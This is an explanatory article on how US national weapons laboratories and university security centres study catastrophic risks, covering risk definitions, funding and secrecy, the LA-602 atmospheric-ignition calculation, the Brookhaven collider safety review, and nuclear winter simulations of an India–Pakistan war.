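# Research on catastrophic risks by national laboratories and academic security centres

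## Who studies catastrophic risks, and how laboratories and centres differ

Catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could kill or harm people on a national or global scale, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by a powerful new technology. National laboratories and academic security centres do much of this work. A government owns or mainly funds a national laboratory and gives it public missions, which often include weapons or defence work. Academic security centres are university units that study war, weapons, biosecurity or extreme risks to inform policy. The two often share staff, but they differ in who funds them, what they may look at and what they may publish.

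### A subject without a record

Nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear war or a deliberately released pandemic by starting from a count of past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of use were the same every year, a run of about eighty years without use would happen about one time in twenty at an annual chance of 3.7 per cent, and nearly every time at one in ten thousand. The record fits both figures, and a government would plan very differently under each.

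The first overall conclusion of *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, is that there are few past cases to learn from. The committee considers even Hiroshima and Nagasaki a limited guide to a war with modern weapons. People also make these risks harder to analyse, because a terrorist group, unlike a reactor pipe, may be an adaptive adversary that watches the defences and changes its plans in response.

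Analysts fill the gap with physical models, evidence from similar events in other settings (such as how people behaved after other disasters), and expert elicitation, which is a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into numbers. The committee found that elicitation is often the only method available for some nuclear risks. It was unsure whether a single figure for the overall risk of nuclear war would help anyone make decisions. It considered narrower estimates more useful, such as the chance that a given detector at a border crossing will catch a given level of radiation.

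### What "risk" means

Much of this work starts from a definition that two engineering consultants wrote down with nuclear reactors in mind. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

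R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". Suppose one accident would kill ten people and has a one in ten chance of happening this year, while another would kill a million and has a one in a million chance. Both have an expected toll of one death, yet nobody would prepare for them in the same way. So Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and consequence separate. If an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging, the result is a risk curve, which gives the chance of at least that much damage for every level of damage. Where the probabilities are themselves uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick asked for a family of curves.

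The table cannot list disasters nobody has thought of, so the researchers added a row for everything else and asked what probability to give it, given that nothing in it has happened yet. This is better than ignoring those disasters. But for unprecedented events, the extra row may account for much of the risk, and there is very little evidence for estimating it.

The definition also depends on how probability is interpreted. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. One-off events can therefore have probabilities, but these depend on what the person assigning them knows. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, a man in Los Angeles with a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have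 seen no risk in reaching for his post, though anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal.

Later writers have kept most of this. The National Academies committee added a fourth question, the time horizon, because a 1 per cent chance over a year is very different from a 1 per cent chance over a century. Paté-Cornell (2025), a Stanford risk analyst, still cites the 1981 paper and describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. If risk depends on what the analyst knows, access to information matters a lot, and a weapons laboratory and a university centre have very different access.

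### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy has seventeen national laboratories, most of which work on energy or basic science. Los Alamos and Sandia, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, work mainly on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a warhead. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department that Congress set up in 2000 to manage the warhead stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025).

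The government owns these sites and sets their aims, while contractors run them. NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts* traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The army used contracts then to attract scientists it could not easily have hired. The legal form today is the federally funded research and development centre, which does research to support an agency's mission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains. NNSA spends over $20 billion a year on nine operating contracts across its sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

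Universities part-own some of the contractors, so laboratories and universities are not entirely separate. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit research firm, as the owners of the company that runs Los Alamos. The University of California also part-owns the company that runs Livermore, along with Bechtel and two other firms. Honeywell runs Sandia alone.

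Los Alamos received $5.13 billion from the Department of Energy for the 2026 fiscal year, of which $4.34 billion, or 85 per cent, was for weapons activities, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). These figures exclude what other agencies pay the laboratory. *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, adds an estimated $225 million from other agencies to the 2027 request, and weapons still make up 86 per cent of the total.

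The "weapons activities" that make up the 85 per cent include much besides weapons science. About $1.27 billion of the Los Alamos money goes to plutonium work, mainly making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The category also covers guards, building repairs and $308 million for advanced simulation and computing. Most work aimed directly at preventing or detecting catastrophe is funded from a much smaller nonproliferation budget of $377 million, which includes $109 million for detecting nuclear explosions and $89 million for countering nuclear terrorism and proliferation. Los Alamos scientists who study other disasters often use machines and skills that the weapons budget paid for.

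Universities lack those machines and skills. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and the laboratories hold the results. Since then they have had to judge without nuclear tests whether ageing warheads still work, so they have become very good at simulating extreme physics and checking the simulations against small experiments. The laboratories have decades of archived data, much of it raw, and keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a think-tank commentary prompted by their new work with AI companies.

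Livermore's El Capitan ranked first in *November 2025* (TOP500, 2025), a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. Machines at Energy Department laboratories also took second and third place. According to Livermore (LLNL, 2024), all three weapons laboratories use El Capitan, and its planned uses include AI assistants trained on classified data. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports plans for two more machines at Los Alamos.

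Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) lists among its facilities a high-containment biology laboratory and a programme that uses seismic signals to detect underground nuclear tests. It also runs the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, whose staff have been on call around the clock since 1979 to predict where plumes of hazardous material will drift. Few forecasting methods in this field have been tried on real disasters, but the centre's staff used theirs on the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents.

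### The university centres

Academic centres are tiny compared with the laboratories, and their main assets are their people and their independence. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) has long had natural scientists and political scientists working together. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, later co-directed it, a fairly typical career move between laboratories and centres. Harvard's Belfer Center grew out of an arms control programme that the biochemist Paul Doty started in the 1970s, and it has long worked on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists.

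The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security grew out of public health. Its founder, the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, led the global campaign against smallpox before setting up the centre in 1998 to study biological attacks and epidemics. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has a broader scope. A philosopher, an astronomer and a software entrepreneur founded it in 2012 to study threats to human survival, including those from technologies that barely existed at the time. The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich has closer ties to government than the other two, because the Swiss defence ministry pays for part of its work.

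Foundations and individual donors pay for much of the rest, along with university funds and some government grants. This makes centres dependent on these funders rather than on the weapons budget. The MacArthur Foundation was for years one of the largest private backers of nuclear policy research, and when it wound down its nuclear grants in the early 2020s, centres across the field had to look for new money. The Center for Health Security has relied heavily on one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has its own views about which risks matter most. Readers who discount a laboratory's findings because of who pays for them have reason to discount a centre's findings somewhat too.

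The centres have more freedom to publish than the laboratories. Stanford and Harvard do not allow classified research on their campuses, and a 1985 presidential directive leaves unclassified basic research at universities free of federal publication limits in most cases. A CISAC scholar can tell a newspaper that government policy is dangerous, whereas a Livermore physicist who agrees may say so privately but needs a review before publishing anything that touches on the work. The drawback for the centres is that their scholars often argue about weapons, stockpiles and intelligence they have not seen.

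### Bodies in between

Several organisations try to combine government security work with public research. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) belongs to the university but works largely for the US military and space agencies, with cleared staff on a separate site. It also publishes research, including a study of nuclear war risk. A contributor to that study recounts how the National Academies project began. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, had argued in an article that prestigious scientific bodies should estimate how often nuclear deterrence can be expected to fail, and his proposal eventually led Congress to order the National Academies study. The same contributor then sat on the committee for that study, which had access to classified briefings.

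RAND, a non-profit research organisation that began as an air force project in the 1940s, runs research centres for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security and also takes private grants. It publishes many of its reports for free and gives others only to the client. Livermore's Center for Global Security Research resembles a university centre but is part of the laboratory. It holds workshops on deterrence and new technology for officials, academics and laboratory staff, and publishes unclassified papers. Its authors can consult warhead designers in person, but they also work for the laboratory whose mission they write about.

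### Counterparts elsewhere

Britain divides the work differently. The Atomic Weapons Establishment makes its warheads, while the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a defence ministry agency, handles chemical and biological defence at Porton Down. Dstl scientists there identified the nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It is a state body but publishes much more than a weapons laboratory would.

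Unlike Los Alamos, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory works only on protection against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, none of which the country has. It also analyses samples for the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In China, the nearest equivalent to the American weapons laboratories is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads and also employs arms control researchers. It worked with the US laboratories on nuclear security in the 1990s, until American accusations of Chinese espionage ended the exchange. Outsiders now know much less about its research than about that of the American laboratories.

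### What secrecy does to peer review

A journal normally sends a paper to specialists who had no part in the work, and after publication anyone can try to repeat or refute the result. Classification interferes with both steps. Reviewers need a security clearance and a reason to see the particular material, which limits the pool mostly to current and former employees of a handful of employers. The barrier is especially broad for nuclear weapons, because US law treats design information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

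The laboratories have substitutes for journal peer review. Los Alamos and Livermore examine each other's warhead assessments, and JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has reviewed weapons questions for the government since 1960. Secret work is therefore still reviewed, and the reviewers may well see more of the data than a journal referee does. But everyone else has to take their verdict on trust, usually without learning what the objections were. Plenty of laboratory research does appear in ordinary journals, including papers on both sides of the dispute over nuclear winter. However, laboratories publish only some of their work, and outsiders cannot tell what is missing. If no laboratory has published a worrying result about some danger, that is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

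Livermore announced in July 2026 that it would lead ten projects in a federal AI programme. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that campaigns against weapons work at the laboratory, points out that the announcement did not include the projects' funding or the facilities they would use. The group fears that safety and environmental decisions will depend on classified data and proprietary software that public reviewers cannot examine. Its examples of what might go wrong are conjecture so far, but outside reviewers do depend on access to documents.

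The second phase of the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is public only as an abridgement of a restricted report. Congress commissioned the study, and the committee members had security clearances and spent seven months in classified meetings. Part of the report concerns the Department of Homeland Security's assessments of nuclear, chemical and biological terrorism. The department had written that it meets regularly with other agencies to make sure the right experts vet the results, but the committee added in a footnote that it "had no opportunity to validate this claim."

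Access was useful in another case. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains the models that the Pentagon uses to predict the effects of a nuclear war, and the committee found that they cover only prompt military effects, chiefly blast and some fallout. They leave out the longer-term damage to society, infrastructure and climate, which university scientists had been publishing about openly since the 1980s.

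## Calculations that ask whether a disaster is physically possible

For some feared catastrophes, physicists can ask whether the laws of nature allow the event at all before they estimate its likelihood. If the event is impossible, the scenario is removed from Kaplan and Garrick's table. National laboratories have had to determine whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

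### Igniting the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the first of these fears in 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley of physicists working towards an atomic bomb. An explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion then heated the next layer of air enough, the burning could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb was exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945.

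The best-known calculation came a year after the test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it up in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602, which stayed secret until 1979. They compared two rates. Fusing two nitrogen nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), mostly as fast-moving fragments that hit other nuclei and keep them hot. That is the gain. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays, and air is transparent enough for the X-rays to escape. That is the loss. The burning can spread only if the gain beats the loss, so the authors defined a safety factor:

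safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

If the ratio of energy lost to energy gained is above 1, the reaction dies out. Since the fusion rate was unknown, the calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse and that every fusion would yield the full 17.7 MeV. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to "only about 1.6" just above a temperature of 10 MeV, according to the abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces.

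According to Wiescher and Langanke, 10 MeV is about a hundred billion degrees, whereas a real explosion heats the air to a few million. A small pocket of very hot air would not be enough either, because the fragments would leave it before giving up their energy. The paper puts the minimum at a sphere more than 50 metres in radius. Even if all the energy went into the air, a bomb would have to fission over a thousand tonnes of material to heat that much air to 10 MeV, compared with about a kilogram in the Trinity test. According to the abstract, also quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no bomb then under consideration could produce such temperatures, and in a large enough volume X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

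The authors were less confident on the last page, where they left open a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

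The assumed fusion rate was meant to be pessimistic, but with a safety factor of 1.6, a rate 60 per cent higher would have eliminated the margin at that temperature. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure the rate, which turned out to be lower than assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later said that for security reasons nobody had told them directly why anyone wanted the data. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, worked out more generally what a self-spreading nuclear explosion would need, and found that neither the air nor the oceans could support one. Even if the sea had twenty times its actual share of heavy hydrogen, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, whereas the largest ever tested, in 1961, released 50 megatons.

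### The Brookhaven collider review

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A magazine reader feared that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea in his reply but brought up another disaster, which he called "not plausible". The press took an interest anyway. Before the end of the month, the laboratory's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). They finished it by the end of September, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records their advice that nothing warranted a delay.

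Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the version of the report for physicists, looked at three events. For black holes, one number is enough. A mass M squeezed into a radius R becomes a black hole when

k = 2GM/Rc²

reaches 1, where G is the strength of gravity and c the speed of light. The authors put all the energy of a collision into the smallest region they could justify and got 10⁻²². They saw no point in refining it.

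Another fear was that the vacuum of empty space is only temporarily stable, as physicists have speculated, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggested that RHIC's energies were far too low to cause this, but the authors admitted that theory alone could not rule it out completely.

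Most of "Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" deals with strangelets, the danger that Wilczek had raised. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to survive at least briefly, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to produce one. The charge matters because ordinary nuclei are positive and repel a positive strangelet. A negative one would pull in a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat. The review identifies no firm barrier that would stop this growth once it had begun.

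They considered every condition unlikely, the last one especially. A heavy-ion collision is extremely hot, while a strangelet is a cold, loosely bound object, so making one this way is like making an ice cube in a furnace. The authors also put a number on it, using data from an older Brookhaven accelerator. There, each extra proton or neutron that joined a clump cut the yield to about 0.02 of what it had been, and they took a further factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. A negative strangelet the size of a 20-particle nucleus needs 18 particles more than the two-particle clump they started from, and 22 strange quarks:

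0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision

The plan was for about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet came to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

### Cosmic rays and the Moon

A number like 10⁻³⁵ is only as reliable as the theory behind it, so Jaffe and colleagues looked for evidence that did not depend on models of strangelet production. Cosmic rays, which include fast iron nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Because the Moon has no atmosphere, many of these nuclei strike iron in its soil. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ such collisions have occurred over the Moon's lifetime without converting it into strange matter.

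How much does a clean record prove? Suppose each of N independent trials has the same chance p of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

For eighty years without nuclear use, this gives the 3.7 per cent a year mentioned earlier. For the Moon, it gives 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per collision, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ over RHIC's planned lifetime, provided the trials are comparable.

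The lunar collisions are not quite comparable to RHIC's. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon the target is stationary and the debris moves forward, so most strangelets would hit other nuclei and break up before they stopped. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues divided their counts by a million, somewhat more than the worst of their four production models required. Most of the lunar collisions also had less energy than RHIC's and involved iron instead of gold. The table applies the 3/N rule to the reduced counts, with "gold" covering all the heaviest nuclei.

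| Collisions on the Moon | Count after the reduction | 95% upper limit on disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 95 per cent |

The evidence from the Moon therefore ranges from very strong to almost worthless, depending on how closely natural collisions must match those at RHIC. The bottom row includes only as many natural collisions as RHIC planned to produce, which rules out very little. The authors preferred the top row because theory and earlier experiments suggested that strangelets form more readily at lower energies.

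The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz had made a more pessimistic assumption, that collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, in which case none would survive on the Moon. They therefore considered cosmic rays hitting each other in deep space, where a strangelet could drift into a newly forming star and convert it, in an explosion like a supernova. From the number of supernovae that astronomers see, they calculated that the probability of disaster over RHIC's life was at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. That bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm at RHIC but decay before a star can capture them. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found several such ways the bounds could fail, some of them new, but noted that they do not weaken the theoretical case against strangelets.

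Jaffe and colleagues conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They thought those assumptions bent the laws of physics, and they rested their case mainly on theory. They also declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent took up that question in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complaining that hardly anyone had seriously asked how improbable the end of the world must be before an experiment may go ahead. Even a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing the six billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths.

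### Disasters that leave no witnesses

The vacuum scenario has a different problem, because nobody would be left to record a collision that destroyed the vacuum here. Jaffe and colleagues cited an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and inferred that RHIC's collisions were safe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that such survival records give a false sense of security. The 3/N rule works because a high p makes a clean record unlikely, but if a disaster would kill all observers, any observer will find a clean record whatever p is. Our survival is consistent with our region of space typically being sterilised every 10,000 years, with the Earth an extremely lucky exception.

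Because no one would be left to observe Earth's destruction, researchers look instead at objects whose destruction we would have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers would detect such an object by its gravitational pull on its neighbours. The Moon, very old stars and planets around other stars provide further evidence. This evidence has a gap if a planet's destruction would release particles that then destroyed the Earth. Old stars narrow the gap, since they should catch such particles more easily than planets do.

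These arguments don't cover vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and so without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed. If sterilising events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If a region survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters, such a late date makes a τ below 1.1 billion years implausible at 99.9 per cent confidence. They combined this limit with the Brookhaven review's conclusion that nature would cause any such disasters at least a thousand times as often as colliders, and calculated an annual accelerator risk below 10⁻¹².

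Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation-date argument contains a fundamental error, because many of the catastrophes would not happen in the way it requires. Hostile space-colonising robots, one of Tegmark and Bostrom's own examples, would presumably head for existing planets instead of waiting for new ones to form. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in the longer version of their paper for spotting loopholes in the first version. The factor of a thousand is also open to doubt, since worst-case assumptions about strangelets can make the natural record irrelevant, as the review itself showed. The evidence from other planets and stars is more reliable than the 10⁻¹² figure.

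### The chance that the argument is wrong

At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human being is that reliable about anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates such a number is giving the chance of disaster on the condition that the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

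P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Say a calculation gives a one in a billion chance of disaster, arguments of this kind have a fatal flaw one time in a thousand, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if this argument were flawed. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total.

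Ord and colleagues, who used the risk estimates for CERN's Large Hadron Collider as their test case, say an argument can fail because of a flaw in the theory, the modelling or the arithmetic. Good physicists make all three kinds of mistake. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that the accelerators of the time could not make black holes. In 1954 a Los Alamos hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

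The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), for which there is usually no data. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a flaw in the lunar evidence would not make strangelets any easier to produce. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the example's total falls back to about 10⁻⁹. The formula does show that a single argument cannot justify claiming a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰.

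Several arguments are more reliable than one if they can fail independently. Three such arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of error, would all be wrong only one time in a billion. If they share an assumption, however, the chance that all three fail is at least the chance that the assumption is false. Most of the Brookhaven arguments against strangelets rely on the same theory of quarks, so the lunar evidence is useful despite its gaps.

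Review can lower P(not A), the probability that the argument is wrong. If reviewers would catch nine fatal flaws in ten and find none, a one in a thousand chance of error drops to about one in ten thousand, and the total in the example drops from 10⁻⁶ to roughly 10⁻⁷. A second team can reduce the chance of error by another factor of ten only if it does not tend to miss the same flaws as the first, so it should ideally start from scratch or, like Oak Ridge, replace an assumption with a measurement. The Brookhaven panel was not independent in this sense, because the laboratory's director had picked its members and one of them had already given an opinion in print. But its review was public, and within a year Kent, a Cambridge physicist who had no part in it, had published a list of loopholes. LA-602 could not be checked in this way by anyone without a security clearance until 1979.

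## Simulations of the climate after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is a long, worldwide cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere above has almost no rain, so smoke that gets there can dim the sun for years. Since the 1980s, scientists at weapons laboratories and universities have argued mainly about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. Both sides find severe cooling when they put enough smoke high enough in their climate models. This makes nuclear winter harder to dismiss than the ignition of the atmosphere, which physicists could dismiss even on pessimistic assumptions.

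### From warheads to harvests

All these studies follow the same chain. Bombs set fire to part of a city, some of the fuel there burns, some of what burns turns into black carbon (the light-absorbing part of soot), and some of the black carbon reaches the stratosphere. As a product:

S = N × A × F × b × e × h

S is the black carbon in the stratosphere, N the number of detonations, A the area each one burns, F the fuel per unit area, b the fraction of the fuel that burns, e the black carbon produced per kilogram of fuel burned, and h the fraction of that black carbon that reaches the stratosphere.

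Take a hundred bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, each burning 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. Suppose that the cities hold 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre (160 kilograms per square metre), that all of it burns, that 3 per cent becomes black carbon and that 80 per cent of that gets up high. Then

S = 100 × (1.3 × 10⁷ m²) × (160 kg/m²) × 1 × 0.03 × 0.8 ≈ 5 × 10⁹ kg

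The best-known studies of a war between India and Pakistan assume that 5 million tonnes, or 5 teragrams (Tg), of soot rises high into the atmosphere. Reducing the fuel load to 1 gram per square centimetre and the share of soot that rises that high to 20 per cent lowers the total to 0.08 Tg, about a sixty-fourth as much. Both this fuel load and the higher one that gives 5 Tg come from published studies of the same war.

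The product only organizes the estimate, because its factors depend on one another. More fuel can make a hotter fire that lifts smoke higher, so a larger F can raise h. Fuel buried under rubble may run short of oxygen, which lowers b. Only a simulation of the fire can capture these links.

Modellers add the soot from a nuclear war to the atmosphere in a climate model. The soot absorbs sunlight, cooling the ground below and warming the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher. Modellers run the model several times with the soot and several times without it, changing the starting weather slightly each time. The average difference between the two sets is their estimate of the war's effect, and the spread within each set shows how much of that difference could be due to chance.

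Crop models estimate how the changed climate would affect harvests. In a 2020 study, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used six of them to simulate harvests after a war that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In the simulations, world production over five years fell by about 13 per cent for maize and 11 per cent for wheat. These figures assume that amount of soot, so they can be no more reliable than the estimates of fire and smoke behind it.

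### Sagan, Teller and the 1980s

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning forests could darken the sky after a nuclear war. The following year Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (known as TTAPS) also included smoke from burning cities. They simulated the effects of smoke and dust from wars of several thousand megatons with a one-dimensional climate model, in which a single column of air represents a whole region. Simulated temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, if aimed at city centres, caused months of frost in the model. These figures were rough because a single column has no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to keep the coasts warm.

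In August 1983, a few months before the TTAPS paper appeared, Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, presented preliminary results at a conference in Sicily. He expected the interiors of the northern continents to cool by perhaps a few tens of degrees for weeks or months, with much less cooling near the coasts and little direct effect in the southern hemisphere. He listed many shortcomings in his calculation, but its results broadly supported those of TTAPS. Later three-dimensional models that included oceans and winds gave milder cooling, which some scientists called a "nuclear autumn".

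*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts the public quarrel between Carl Sagan, the Cornell astronomer on the TTAPS team, and Edward Teller of Livermore. Sagan argued that smoke from an enemy's burning cities could ruin the attacker's own harvests, so a first strike might be suicidal even if the enemy never retaliated. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to Ross, Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

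There is some evidence that leaders paid attention to the research. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Ronald Reagan mentioned the "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1810s, and scientists who thought that nobody could win a nuclear war. In a report the next month, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which the administration already favoured. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been a great stimulus to act, but he was speaking some fifteen years later and had also had strong economic reasons to cut the Soviet arsenal. It is well documented that both leaders knew of the research, but much less clear that it led to any cuts in warheads.

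### One hundred small bombs

The end of the Cold War made the superpower scenarios seem less urgent. In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues modelled a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over the other's cities. Los Alamos and Livermore have since modelled the same war, making it the field's closest equivalent to a repeated experiment.

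Michael Mills and colleagues published the fullest climate results from the university side in 2014. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess 2020), a comparison by a retired meteorologist, describes their method. They did not simulate any fires. They used an estimate of the fuel in each city, based on population density and on data from rich countries, which Toon's group had halved for the developing world. From this they put 5 Tg of soot into the model at a height of roughly 9 to 13.5 kilometres. They took the height from simulations of two real fires, the Hamburg firestorm of the Second World War and a 2001 wildfire in Canada. They also assumed that rain would remove 20 per cent of the soot.

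In the simulation, the soot began below the stratosphere, which starts at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. Sunlight heated the soot, and 60 to 70 per cent of it rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The Earth's surface cooled by more than 1°C on average, to its coldest in a thousand years, and some of the cooling lasted more than twenty years. Frosts shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days. The hot soot also sped up the reactions that destroy ozone, and the ozone layer lost 20 to 50 per cent of its ozone over populated areas.

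At Los Alamos, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fireball and the fire as well as the climate. They modelled a fire in a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, because they needed detailed data on buildings and vegetation and because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. They ran the fire for 40 minutes and passed soot from 11 minutes of it to the climate model. A hundred such fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The effect on global temperature was small and distinguishable from natural variation only in the first five years. They called significant cooling from a regional exchange "highly unlikely".

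Reisner and colleagues used the same climate model as Mills's group, and when they started it with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same cooling. The two groups therefore agree about what soot would do at that height but disagree about whether it would get there.

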